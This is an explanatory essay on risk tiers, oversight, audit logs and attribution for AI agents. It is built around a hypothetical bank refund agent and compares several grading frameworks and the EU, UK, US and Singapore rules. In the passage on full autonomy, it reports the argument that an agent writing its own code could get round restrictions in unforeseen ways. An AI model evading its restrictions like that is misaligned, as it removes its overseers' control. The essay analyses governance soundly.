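# Risk tiers for deploying AI agents, and whether transparency, auditability and attribution can make them work

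## What is an AI agent, and why sort its uses by risk?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. A risk tier is a grade for one deployment of an agent, meaning its use in one organisation with particular data, permissions and limits. The grade reflects how much harm the deployment could do and determines which duties apply. A low tier might require only an entry in an inventory, while a high one might require independent testing, human approval of certain actions and detailed records.

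Companies now run so many agents that judging each use separately is hard. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an in-house platform, and the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written, human-reviewed code changes a week.

A chatbot takes a message and returns text. If the text is wrong, usually nothing happens until a person acts on it. An agent can act on its own mistake, which is why, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an erroneous recommendation can matter more once an agent has the authority to carry it out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from other AI systems by a loop in which the model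 plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result, and repeats until it finishes the task.

Ordinary software around the model makes the loop possible. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the harness. It turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and can pause for a person's approval. Another layer, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and often a memory of earlier steps. An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent, which may do the same. A delegation chain is the sequence from a person's instruction, through one or more agents and tools, to the final action.

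None of this software makes the model reliable. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and respond differently to small changes in wording. When the model runs in a loop, an error in one step becomes input to the next.

### The refund agent

In a hypothetical case, a bank licenses a refund agent from a software vendor, which built it on a language model from an AI company. A customer writes that a shop charged them twice for the same $140 purchase. The agent reads the account, finds two identical charges, and confirms through an outside service that the shop has not already refunded one of them. The agent then refunds $140 and emails the customer. No employee has looked at the case, because the bank lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without approval.

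| What the refund agent can do | Data involved | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Contact details, card transactions, earlier refunds | Cannot change a record |
| Query an outside service | Merchant, date and amount of a charge | Disputed charges only |
| Email customers | Name, address on file, outcome of the claim | Only the customer concerned |
| Pay refunds | Account number and amount | $200 each; an employee approves anything larger |

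Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mostly by how easily someone can undo them. On their list, reading a record has no side effects, a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and a payment is irreversible. They put contact with third parties in the same class as messages to customers. That includes the outside query, which is easy to mistake for reading but sends details of a customer's purchase to another company. The $200 limit caps each payment but not the total, so a fault that let through 1,000 false claims at the limit would cost the bank $200,000.

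Most companies deploy agents more cautiously than this. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that customer-facing agents were mainly used for narrower tasks, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from approved sources.

Several parties control different parts of the refund agent. The developers are the AI company, which trains the model and decides when to update it, and the vendor, which writes the software around the model. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may access and do. The bank issues the credentials, chooses the tools and sets the $200 limit.

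The customer is the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. The customer can ask for a refund but has no authority over the bank's money. That authority comes from the bank, so the bank is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. With a personal assistant that books someone's flights, the user and principal would be the same person. If the customer sends the complaint through their own agent, the bank's agent is dealing with a system that nobody at the bank governs. Reid and colleagues warn deployers not to miss this case.

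The regulator, here a banking supervisor, operates none of these controls. It can make rules, ask questions and impose penalties, but it depends on the evidence the other parties can provide. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) warns that accountability can become diffuse among so many parties unless they define their roles clearly. For example, if the AI company updates the model, the refund agent may behave differently even though nobody at the bank decided to change it.

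### Three scales with similar names

People grade agents by autonomy, by capability and by risk, and they often mix the grades up.

An agent's autonomy level describes how much it does without a person. Feng and colleagues treat this as a design decision and name their five levels after the user's role, from operator to observer. With the same model and tools, the bank could require an employee to approve every refund, or let the agent issue refunds without approval. A highly autonomous agent isn't necessarily very dangerous. In one of their examples, an agent that can only call a calculator may process large volumes of sums in the background without supervision.

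A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. AI laboratories set these thresholds in their safety frameworks and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks that exploit them, without a human directing every step.

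A risk tier rates a particular deployment. Suppose the bank uses one model to schedule staff meetings, run the refund agent, and release large transfers to other banks. The capability grade is the same in all three uses, and the autonomy level could be too, but the possible harm differs greatly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* sorts deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure and puts financial account management in the "High" tier, where harm is significant but recoverable. The refund agent probably belongs there, because the bank can absorb the loss of a mistaken $200 payment even if it may never get the money back. The meeting scheduler would sit lower and the transfer agent, arguably, higher. A single product can also change tier depending on how it is deployed. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only credentials in a sealed test environment poses a different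 risk from the same agent with live credentials.

So a modest model with authority over large transfers may deserve a higher tier than Astra arranging meetings. Capability still matters, since a model that can find security flaws might get past limits that would stop a weaker one. Autonomy can also raise the tier. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the top two of five autonomy levels push a system towards Tier 3 even when its capabilities alone would indicate Tier 2. The paper's rationale is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction.

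In practice, an agent's capability can be rated separately from its permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent could do on its own and another for what its deployer allows. In both of its real deployments, the allowed level was one below what the agent's capability would have supported. But most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

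The vocabulary is confusing because "tier" doesn't always refer to risk. Hsu and colleagues use "autonomy tiers" to mean levels of autonomy. Reid and colleagues use "governance tiers" to sort systems by whether one organisation, a group under shared rules, or nobody in particular governs the agents involved.

Autonomy levels have the longest history. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate undersea vehicles remotely and how humans and computers divide the work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated levels of automation back to their ten-level scale. A better-known scale, for cars, is in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering association first issued in 2014. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to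 Level 5, full automation. The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can operate at different levels during one trip. Risk tiers apply the same idea to agents when they grade the use rather than the product.

*A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) credits the SAE levels with giving manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language, which explains much of their appeal to people who write rules for agents. The analogy is limited because a car carries passengers, while an agent can do almost anything its tools permit. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider autonomy together with the setting, the permitted actions and the surrounding controls. An SAE level follows the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Hsu and colleagues instead look at conduct, and if the logs show employees approving everything by reflex, they grade the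 agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

### The case for tiers

The simplest argument for sorting uses by risk is that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. A scheduling assistant should not need the same safeguards as an agent that works with patients, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes. Problems arise when organisations carry light safeguards over into serious uses. Strict safeguards on low-risk uses are wasteful. If every meeting scheduler needed an independent assessor, assessors would have less time for the agents that move money.

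*Risk Tiers*, a 2025 memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers advanced AI systems in general, but its reasoning also applies to deployments of agents. Tiers require a company to state in advance how much expected harm it will accept and what it will do above that level. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. A company that has published such cut-offs will find it harder to move them when a profitable product is waiting. Capability tests are relatively easy to run, but they are not enough on their own because the harm depends on who uses the system and in what surroundings. Caputo and colleagues call who should choose the cut-offs a political question, and without regulation the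 companies choose them.

Tiers could also give buyers and regulators common terms. Hsu and colleagues describe a market in which banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each use their own vocabulary, so a supervisor can hardly compare two banks' agents or notice that one is an outlier. Lawmakers have also sorted AI into categories of use, as in the EU's AI Act.

An agent's risk can also change after it has been assigned a tier. Hsu and colleagues propose a documented claim about each agent's reliability, called a Profile, and list the events that would ordinarily void it. These include a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new paths of delegation, and a change of model that could alter behaviour the bank had already tested. A tier can work the same way. If the bank raised the refund limit to $2,000, or let the agent close accounts, the old tier would lapse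 until someone had reassessed the agent. Without such a trigger, an agent can gain powers one at a time without anyone reviewing them together.

The main objection to risk tiers is that a single grade leaves out too much. Reid and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the deployer for a similar reason, because the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. This is a strong argument against treating a tier as the complete list of what an agent needs. It is a weaker argument against treating a tier as a minimum, since the deployer pays for the controls it chooses, and customers bear some of the harm if it chooses too few.

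### What the duties rest on

One ordinary duty for the refund agent is to get an employee's approval for every payment above $200. A block in the payment software would enforce this whether or not anyone was watching. But a supervisor, or a customer with a complaint, still needs a way to find out whether the block exists, whether it worked, and who approved the exceptions.

Transparency means that outsiders can learn how an agent works, how its developers tested it, what limits it has and how it behaves. Auditability means leaving enough trustworthy evidence to decide afterwards whether the people responsible kept the rules. Most of this evidence is in the audit trail, the stored record of the agent's actions, the approvals and their context. The evidence is more reliable in a tamper-evident log, which is built so that others can detect later changes. Attribution means linking an action or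 a harm to the agents, people and organisations behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes attribution among the basic functions that shared infrastructure for agents should serve. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has separate principles for traceable identity and for auditability.

Transparency, auditability and attribution need separate treatment because a bank can have one without the others. It might publish its $200 rule but keep no record of approvals, so outsiders would know the policy but couldn't check whether the bank follows it. It might keep a complete log but have forty employees approve refunds through one shared login. An auditor could then confirm that somebody approved a $900 refund, but not who. Or the bank might keep excellent records, with names, that no customer or supervisor knows to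 ask for.

The risk tier depends on the same evidence. Without a record of which model the refund agent was running in March, nobody can show that an update in April should have triggered a review.

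## How does a framework put an agent in a tier?

To put an agent in a tier, an assessor has to describe the agent, turn the description into a grade, and look up the duties that come with that grade. Most published frameworks cover only part of this process. Some describe agents in detail but leave the grading to the reader. Others supply a formula, but these formulas differ so much that the same scores can put an agent at the bottom of one scale and the top of another.

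### Describing the agent

The simplest descriptions use autonomy alone. The bank could build its refund agent at any of the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose.

| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | An employee works through the claim and asks the agent to look things up |
| L2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the work, and the employee can take over the agent's share at any time |
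| L3 | Consultant | The agent runs the claim and asks for advice; the employee can comment but may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent runs the claim and stops only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The agent settles every claim; the employee can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

The refund agent is closest to L4 because the bank requires approval only above $200. The fit is imperfect because the levels are based on the user's role, and here the user is the customer requesting the refund, while any approval comes from an employee. For a risk tier, the employee's role matters more because the employee can stop a bad payment.

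Neighbouring levels can carry much the same risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so once its user gives a simple approval.

They propose finding an agent's level by running the agent on a set of tasks with a helper. The helper does nothing in the first round, and an agent that still reaches the required success rate is rated L5. If it fails, the helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, then gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to pass. This test is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. An agent that has to wait for approval would stall in the first round, as it should. But an agent that asks for advice and carries on when none comes could move up a level just because its developer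 gave it a better model.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four scales: autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks an agent can handle) and efficacy (its power to change its surroundings). The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines how much the agent can alter, from nothing to almost everything, with where it acts (in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or directly on the physical world). An agent with slight powers over physical objects scores 3, the same as one with moderate powers that can act only through people.

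Their worked examples show differences that a single scale would miss. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo scores only 1 for efficacy and generality because it can only play Go, whereas Claude scores 3 on both. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality.

The refund agent would get perhaps 4 for autonomy, since it handles whole claims alone under stated conditions, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Efficacy is harder to grade because the agent acts on the bank's real payment system with no person in between, but moves nothing physical. Claude scores 3 for efficacy partly because it can operate other software directly, so the refund agent is probably a 3 too.

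Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match oversight to individual scales and give no rule for combining these four numbers into a tier. An agent at autonomy 1 may need only periodic review, while one at autonomy 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They present the efficacy grid as a rule of thumb that still needs work for each sector.

Hsu and colleagues also decline to add things up. Their Profile ties the claim of reliability to a boundary, which they write as

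S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the setting in which the agent may work, A⁺ and A⁻ the classes of action it may and may not take, and C the controls around it. For the refund agent, the setting is dispute resolution in retail banking. The permitted actions are reading records, contacting customers and the outside service, and moving funds. The prohibited ones might include changing access rights and creating other agents. The controls are the $200 limit, the approvals above it and the log.

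A test could show any part of the claim to be false. For instance, if the agent's credentials would let it edit a customer's record, the claim about its permitted actions is false, even if the bank's policy forbids such edits.

The autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4 and depend partly on who takes over when the agent can't continue. A T0 agent only reads and suggests. At T1 a person starts each action, and at T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task while a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined trigger. A T4 agent works without real-time approval. Software blocks anything outside its limits, and the agent must fall back to a safe state that the bank has tested if it can't continue. An agent is classed as U, for unprofiled, when nobody has specified its limits, its fallback or its permitted actions.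 The bank must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

The refund agent is a T3, with the $200 limit as its trigger. Hsu and colleagues think a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable, because people who watch a competent machine tend to become slow and inattentive. To find out whether reviewers really check what they approve, they suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A bank can also slip in proposals that are wrong but harmless, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

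Besides the T number, the Profile records details such as how sensitive the data is and how many people the agent affects. A bank or supervisor can use all of this to sort agents by risk, but has to set the cutoffs itself.

### Turning a description into a number

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do provide a formula. It applies to single actions rather than whole deployments. For each action, a language model proposes the relevant dimensions of risk, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and scores each one from 0 to 1. A person can correct the model's work, and the system asks for help when it detects uncertainty. The overall score is a weighted average:

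score = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + …) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the action's risk on the first dimension, averaged over the contexts where it arises, and u₁ is that dimension's weight. In the sample bands, the system automatically approves actions scoring below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and refers those at 60 or above to a person.

In one example, an agent that fills in web forms is about to open an account on an untrusted site. It scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. Its overall score is 58, two points below the level at which a person would make the decision. The agent therefore stops to confirm which email address to use and, if the site's user is unverified, requires an extra identity check.

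The choice of weights could easily account for those two points. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possibility, giving 50% of the weight to dimensions that apply everywhere, 40% to those specific to an industry and 10% to those specific to the action. Nothing in the formula shows that this split is right, and a company that dislikes a score can change it by adjusting the weights, without changing the agent.

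### Scoring the refund agent in ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, covers every step from the questionnaire to the resulting duties. The assessor records the agent's type, assigns it one of Feng and colleagues' five levels, and scores twelve dimensions as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high).

The table scores two versions of the refund agent. In the second, the agent can no longer pay refunds itself but prepares each one for an employee to release. An employee also approves every other action.

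| Dimension | Refund agent | Reason | Without power to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Acts alone up to $200, but employees can intervene | 1 |
| Decision scope | 1 | Decides one claim at a time | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | Each step depends on the one before | 2 |
| Action authority | 3 | Executes payments | 2 |
| System reach | 3 | Queries another company's service | 3 |
| Blast radius | 1 | One claim affects one customer | 1 |
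| Persistence | 2 | Remembers details during a case | 2 |
| Reversibility | 2 | The bank can recover some payments but can't unsend an email | 2 |
| Control authority | 1 | Directs no other agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | Reads regulated customer data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | Doesn't combine data across cases | 1 |
| Data egress paths | 2 | Data leaves by email and by the outside query, both restricted | 2 |
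| **Total** | **23** | | **21** |
| **Mean** | **1.92** | | **1.75** |

Some of these scores are debatable. ARC gives a blast radius score of 3 only to agents that are "enterprise-wide or public-facing", and a strict assessor might count an agent that emails customers as public-facing. A fault repeated across 1,000 claims would also affect far more than one customer. Someone who follows Hsu and colleagues in treating payments as irreversible would raise the reversibility score to 3.

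None of this would change the tier. An agent is in Tier 3, high risk, if any dimension scores 3 or if its autonomy level is L5. The refund agent scores 3 on action authority, system reach and data sensitivity. If the bank took away its power to pay, which is its most consequential power, two of those 3s would remain and the agent would stay in Tier 3.

To reach Tier 2, the agent would also have to stop querying the outside service and reading regulated data, which would leave it barely able to investigate a refund.

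The mean doesn't affect this result or any other agent's tier, although the paper describes averaging as a way to tell low risk from medium risk. An agent belongs in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its mean is at least 1.5. But a mean of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. Tier 1 requires every score to be 1 and the mean to be below 1.5, but if every score is 1, the mean is always 1.

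An autonomy level of L3 or L4 can also put an agent in Tier 2 if the agent is on the borderline between Tiers 1 and 2. It isn't clear what would count as borderline, since a single score of 2 is already enough for Tier 2.

These rules put very few combinations of scores in the lower two tiers. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of twelve scores, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the other 527,345, over 99%, lead to Tier 3. Real agents won't be spread evenly over the combinations, but none of ARC's seven sample profiles falls in Tier 1 either.

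### Averages and worst scores

AURA and ARC differ in whether a low score on one dimension can offset a high score on another. Averaging the scores allows this, but under a worst-dimension rule such as ARC's, the highest score alone determines the tier.

Averaging ARC's scores with equal weights, counting a 1 as 0, a 2 as 50 and a 3 as 100, illustrates how much averaging matters. It doesn't reproduce AURA's scoring, which uses its own dimensions and weights.

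| Agent | Total | Average on a 0–100 scale | ARC tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 23 | 46 | 3 |
| Refund agent without power to pay | 21 | 38 | 3 |
| Agent with one 3 and eleven 1s | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent with twelve 2s | 24 | 50 | 2 |

The average falls when the refund agent loses its power to pay, which seems right. But the agent with a single 3 gets a score of 8, and AURA's sample bands would automatically approve an action with that score. If the 3 stands for the power to move unlimited funds, this is a serious mistake. ARC avoids this mistake but has the opposite problem. It puts the agent that scores 2 throughout a tier below the refund agent, which has a lower average.

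To address the first problem, Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate the variance, which shows whether the risk is spread out or concentrated, and recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the variance is high. The agent with a single 3 has a standard deviation of about 28 points, more than three times its average, so this check should catch it. But the sample bands use only the average, so a company that adopted only the bands would miss the agent's concentrated risk.

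*Recursive Governance* (2026) multiplies an agent's impact (up to 10) by its autonomy (up to 5). The total score is 0.6 times that product plus 0.4 times a score for the agent's tools (capped at 20), so the maximum is 38. Confusingly, Tier 1 is the riskiest here and starts at 28.5, while scores below 15.2 fall in Tier 3.

The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from raising the tier. One read-only agent in the paper has 60 tools and scores 9.2, whereas a simple sum would have ranked it near the top. But because of the multiplication, an agent with the highest possible impact and an autonomy of 1 can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so it always ends up in the lowest-risk tier. An assistant that drafts wire transfers for an employee to approve with one click could easily be such an agent, and its low tier is justified only if the employee checks the transfers carefully. Hsu and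 colleagues, who judge by actions alone, consider that kind of assistant riskier than a fully autonomous agent that only reads.

Hsu and colleagues keep their test results separate and set a minimum, which they call a floor, for each critical one. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no Profile, however well it does on average. As with ARC's rule, good results elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. But unlike ARC's rule, this approach keeps the other results visible, so a supervisor can still tell apart two agents that have both passed.

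The ARC paper concedes that a rule this strict could discourage useful but risky products. Its example is ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, and which the paper credits with large gains in clinical efficiency. The paper defends the rule mainly by arguing that low-risk properties, however many, should not offset a high-risk one, because offsetting it draws attention away from the real danger. It adds that developers who learn of the danger early can build in safeguards, and that products without good governance won't survive once the rules become binding.

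The first reply is a good argument against averaging, since a payment agent doesn't become safe because it has no long-term memory. It supports making the high score visible, but ARC goes further and gives every agent with a high score the same grade. Once access to regulated data has put the refund agent in Tier 3, the bank can't improve the grade by lowering the payment limit, or even by removing the power to pay. The early warning that the paper promises developers has to come from the twelve scores, because the tier stays the same when they act on it.

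The problem is worst in financial services and healthcare, where, according to the paper, ARC currently works best, because many agents in those industries handle regulated data. A bank that scored all its agents could find its refund agent, the agent that releases large transfers and a chatbot that reads account balances all in Tier 3. It would still need another way to decide which to inspect first.

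### What comes with the tier

The duties in ARC become heavier with each tier. The paper gives examples for each rather than a complete list.

| Tier | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Validation by a third party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly approval by the board |

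If the refund agent were in Tier 3, an outside assessor would test it before launch, and the bank's board might have to approve an agent that pays out $140 at a time. Whether that is proportionate depends on what the assessor examines. Testing the payment limit and the approval process would be worthwhile even for small refunds, because the same fault could affect thousands of them.

ARC recommends controls based on both the tier and a list of additional risk factors that the assessor ticks, including personal data, financial transactions and connections to external systems. These factors don't change the tier. Removing the refund agent's power to pay might therefore take some payment controls off the bank's list, even though the agent would stay in Tier 3. This weakens the objection to the worst-dimension rule, provided people look at the recommended controls as well as the tier.

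GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has a framework that uses such a list and assigns no overall tier. It is also called ARC, here short for Agentic Risk & Capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) breaks an agent down into its components, its design and its capabilities, meaning what it can do on its own. It links each of these to specific risks, and each risk to technical controls.

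The refund agent would have the capability they call business transactions, which includes making payments, and probably official communication, since it emails customers in the bank's name. If the bank took away the power to pay, the business-transactions risks and their controls would drop off the agent's list. The shorter list is more informative than an unchanged Tier 3, but a supervisor overseeing 500 agents can't rank them by reading 500 lists. Khoo and colleagues do grade the controls by how critical they are, and the most basic ones are compulsory.

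When several agents work together, the TrustX framework gives the whole system the tier of its highest member. If the refund agent passes each email to a second agent that only corrects spelling, the pair is in Tier 3, whatever the second agent would have scored alone. The paper's reason is that one agent's failures can spread through the others. The rule also prevents a company from lowering its tier by splitting a dangerous agent into parts and reporting only the harmless ones.

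The rule can still assign too low a tier. Hsu and colleagues point out that agents can do things together that none could do alone, as when one retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it. ARC would probably catch the third agent, because submitting a transaction is itself a high-risk action, but it would miss a danger that arises only from the combination. For example, two agents might each hold harmless fragments of a customer's history that together reveal a medical condition, and both could be in Tier 2. Hsu and colleagues therefore test and describe the system as a whole. ARC's rule works better as a minimum, and the ARC paper lists multi-agent systems as future work.

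### Should the top of the scale be a ban?

ARC does not prohibit any agent outright. It puts an L5 agent in Tier 3, and a company that accepts the controls may run it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents at the top level.

They rank systems on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to take another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The refund agent is on the fourth level because it chooses what to do and when, but only from functions its developers supplied.

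Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, changed as autonomy increased. For some values, both increased. For example, an agent that does more can save more time, but its mistakes can take longer to fix. For safety, security and privacy, they concluded that the risk rises with autonomy. They found no clear benefit in moving to full autonomy. Their evidence consists of research papers, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, so it supports claims about which harms are plausible at each level, but much less about how often they happen.

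Their security argument is that an agent that can write and run its own code may write new code to get round restrictions in ways no one foresaw. On the lower four levels, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

They also cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for human control, but people caught the error only because they had independent evidence. An employee who approves a $900 refund after reading only the agent's own summary has no such evidence.

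Others would allow high autonomy under certain conditions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world, and for tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's power to affect the world is wholly contained and its capabilities are both significantly limited and reliably aligned with what people want. Few commercial agents would meet all three conditions, so in practice this position is close to a ban.

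*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more permissive approach. Agents could do extensive work without step-by-step supervision inside a mandate their user has approved, but would have to refer any commitment beyond it back to the user. The refund agent already works roughly like this, and its mandate ends at the $200 limit.

Some evidence also suggests that approving every step is a poor form of control. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports usage figures from Anthropic, the AI company. New users, who approved actions one by one, interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users, who let it run, interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic's researchers concluded that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer, and that people should instead be in a position to monitor and intervene. Their conclusion calls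 for some caution because Anthropic sells agents, and the figures don't show whether users interrupted the right actions, or in time. But the figures are evidence against assuming that a person who approves every action supervises more closely than one who watches.

Part of this dispute arises because "fully autonomous" refers to different systems. Feng and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if its user can only watch it or switch it off. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for an agent that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes its own code but waits for approval before running it could be fully autonomous by Mitchell's definition and an L4 on Feng's scale.

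What the ban covers depends on the phrase about constraints. Their table of levels describes the top level only as a model that creates and executes new code, which many coding assistants do. ARC has a category for coding tools that work for more than half an hour at a time and may skip approvals. If the ban covers these tools, it prohibits a class of products that programmers already use. If a sealed test environment counts as a predefined constraint, the ban exempts most of them, which is close to the exception that Feng and colleagues would allow.

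It would also miss some of the most dangerous deployments. If the bank removed the $200 limit and all human approval, the refund agent could empty an account without writing any code, and it would still be on Mitchell and colleagues' fourth level.

Prohibiting particular powers would deal with this more directly. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases its tiers on the number of steps between human checks, on reversibility and on how far a failure could reach. It then sets a hard rule for any harm that is both irreversible and larger than the organisation has agreed to tolerate. The organisation has to prevent such a harm, because detecting it afterwards would be too late. Either the agent must never hold permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate process that has its own authorisation and that no agent runs.

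This seems a better place for the ban than the top of an autonomy scale, because it depends on the possible harm. One mistaken $200 refund would be tolerable, so the agent could keep issuing refunds. A thousand might not be, so the bank would need a daily refund limit that the agent couldn't change. The agent could never release a $50 million transfer by itself, even if it had passed every test for Tier 3.

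## What do governments and regulators ask at each tier?

Of four regimes that matter to a bank that uses AI agents, only the European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to risk classes. Britain's financial regulator applies rules that predate agents and looks at the activity an agent carries out. The regulator of America's national banks has given its examiners a sample tiering method but told banks it doesn't expect them to use it. Singapore's government publishes voluntary guidance that lists risk factors but provides no scale.

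The refund agent therefore has no official tier in Britain or Singapore, and no binding one in the United States. In the EU it probably belongs to a class with very few duties, although the TrustX framework would put the same agent in its top tier.

### The EU classifies by purpose

Accounts of the AI Act usually divide it into four classes.

| Class | What belongs there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
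| Prohibited | Certain practices, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use such a system |
| High risk | Listed uses, such as judging creditworthiness or screening job applicants, and safety parts of some regulated products | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight |
| Transparency | Systems that deal directly with people or generate content | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
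| Minimal | Everything else | Almost no specific duties |

The top-tier ban has little in common with the one that Mitchell and colleagues propose, because it prohibits only particular practices. An agent that works without any human approval is legal as long as it avoids them.

If an agent isn't banned, its class depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider (roughly, the developer who puts the system on the market) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes. The entry that matters most to banks is judging whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Deciding whether a shop charged someone twice isn't on the list, so the refund agent is probably in the transparency class. The vendor's main duty is then to make sure customers know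 they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

The bank could raise the payment limit from $200 to $20,000 and drop human approval without changing the agent's class. But if the vendor added a feature that judges whether a customer can afford an overdraft, the agent would very likely become high-risk, even if an employee approved each decision. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. An agent that only collects a customer's payslips for a loan officer might qualify, but one that scores the customer from those payslips would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

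This differs from the frameworks that score an agent's powers because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan can do lasting damage to someone's life, while a mistaken refund mostly costs the bank money, and banking and payments law already deal with that. An agent's class under the Act is therefore a reasonable guide to the harm the Act was written to prevent, but it indicates almost nothing about how much money the agent could move.

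High-risk status would bring duties for both the vendor and the bank. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor and the bank to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and a bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires. Under Article 14, the vendor must build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank must also tell customers when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

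These rules are weaker on attribution than they first appear. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not explicitly require a bank to log which employee approved which loan, although a bank whose forty employees approve loans through one shared login might still have trouble showing that a trained person was overseeing the agent.

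The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. Lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

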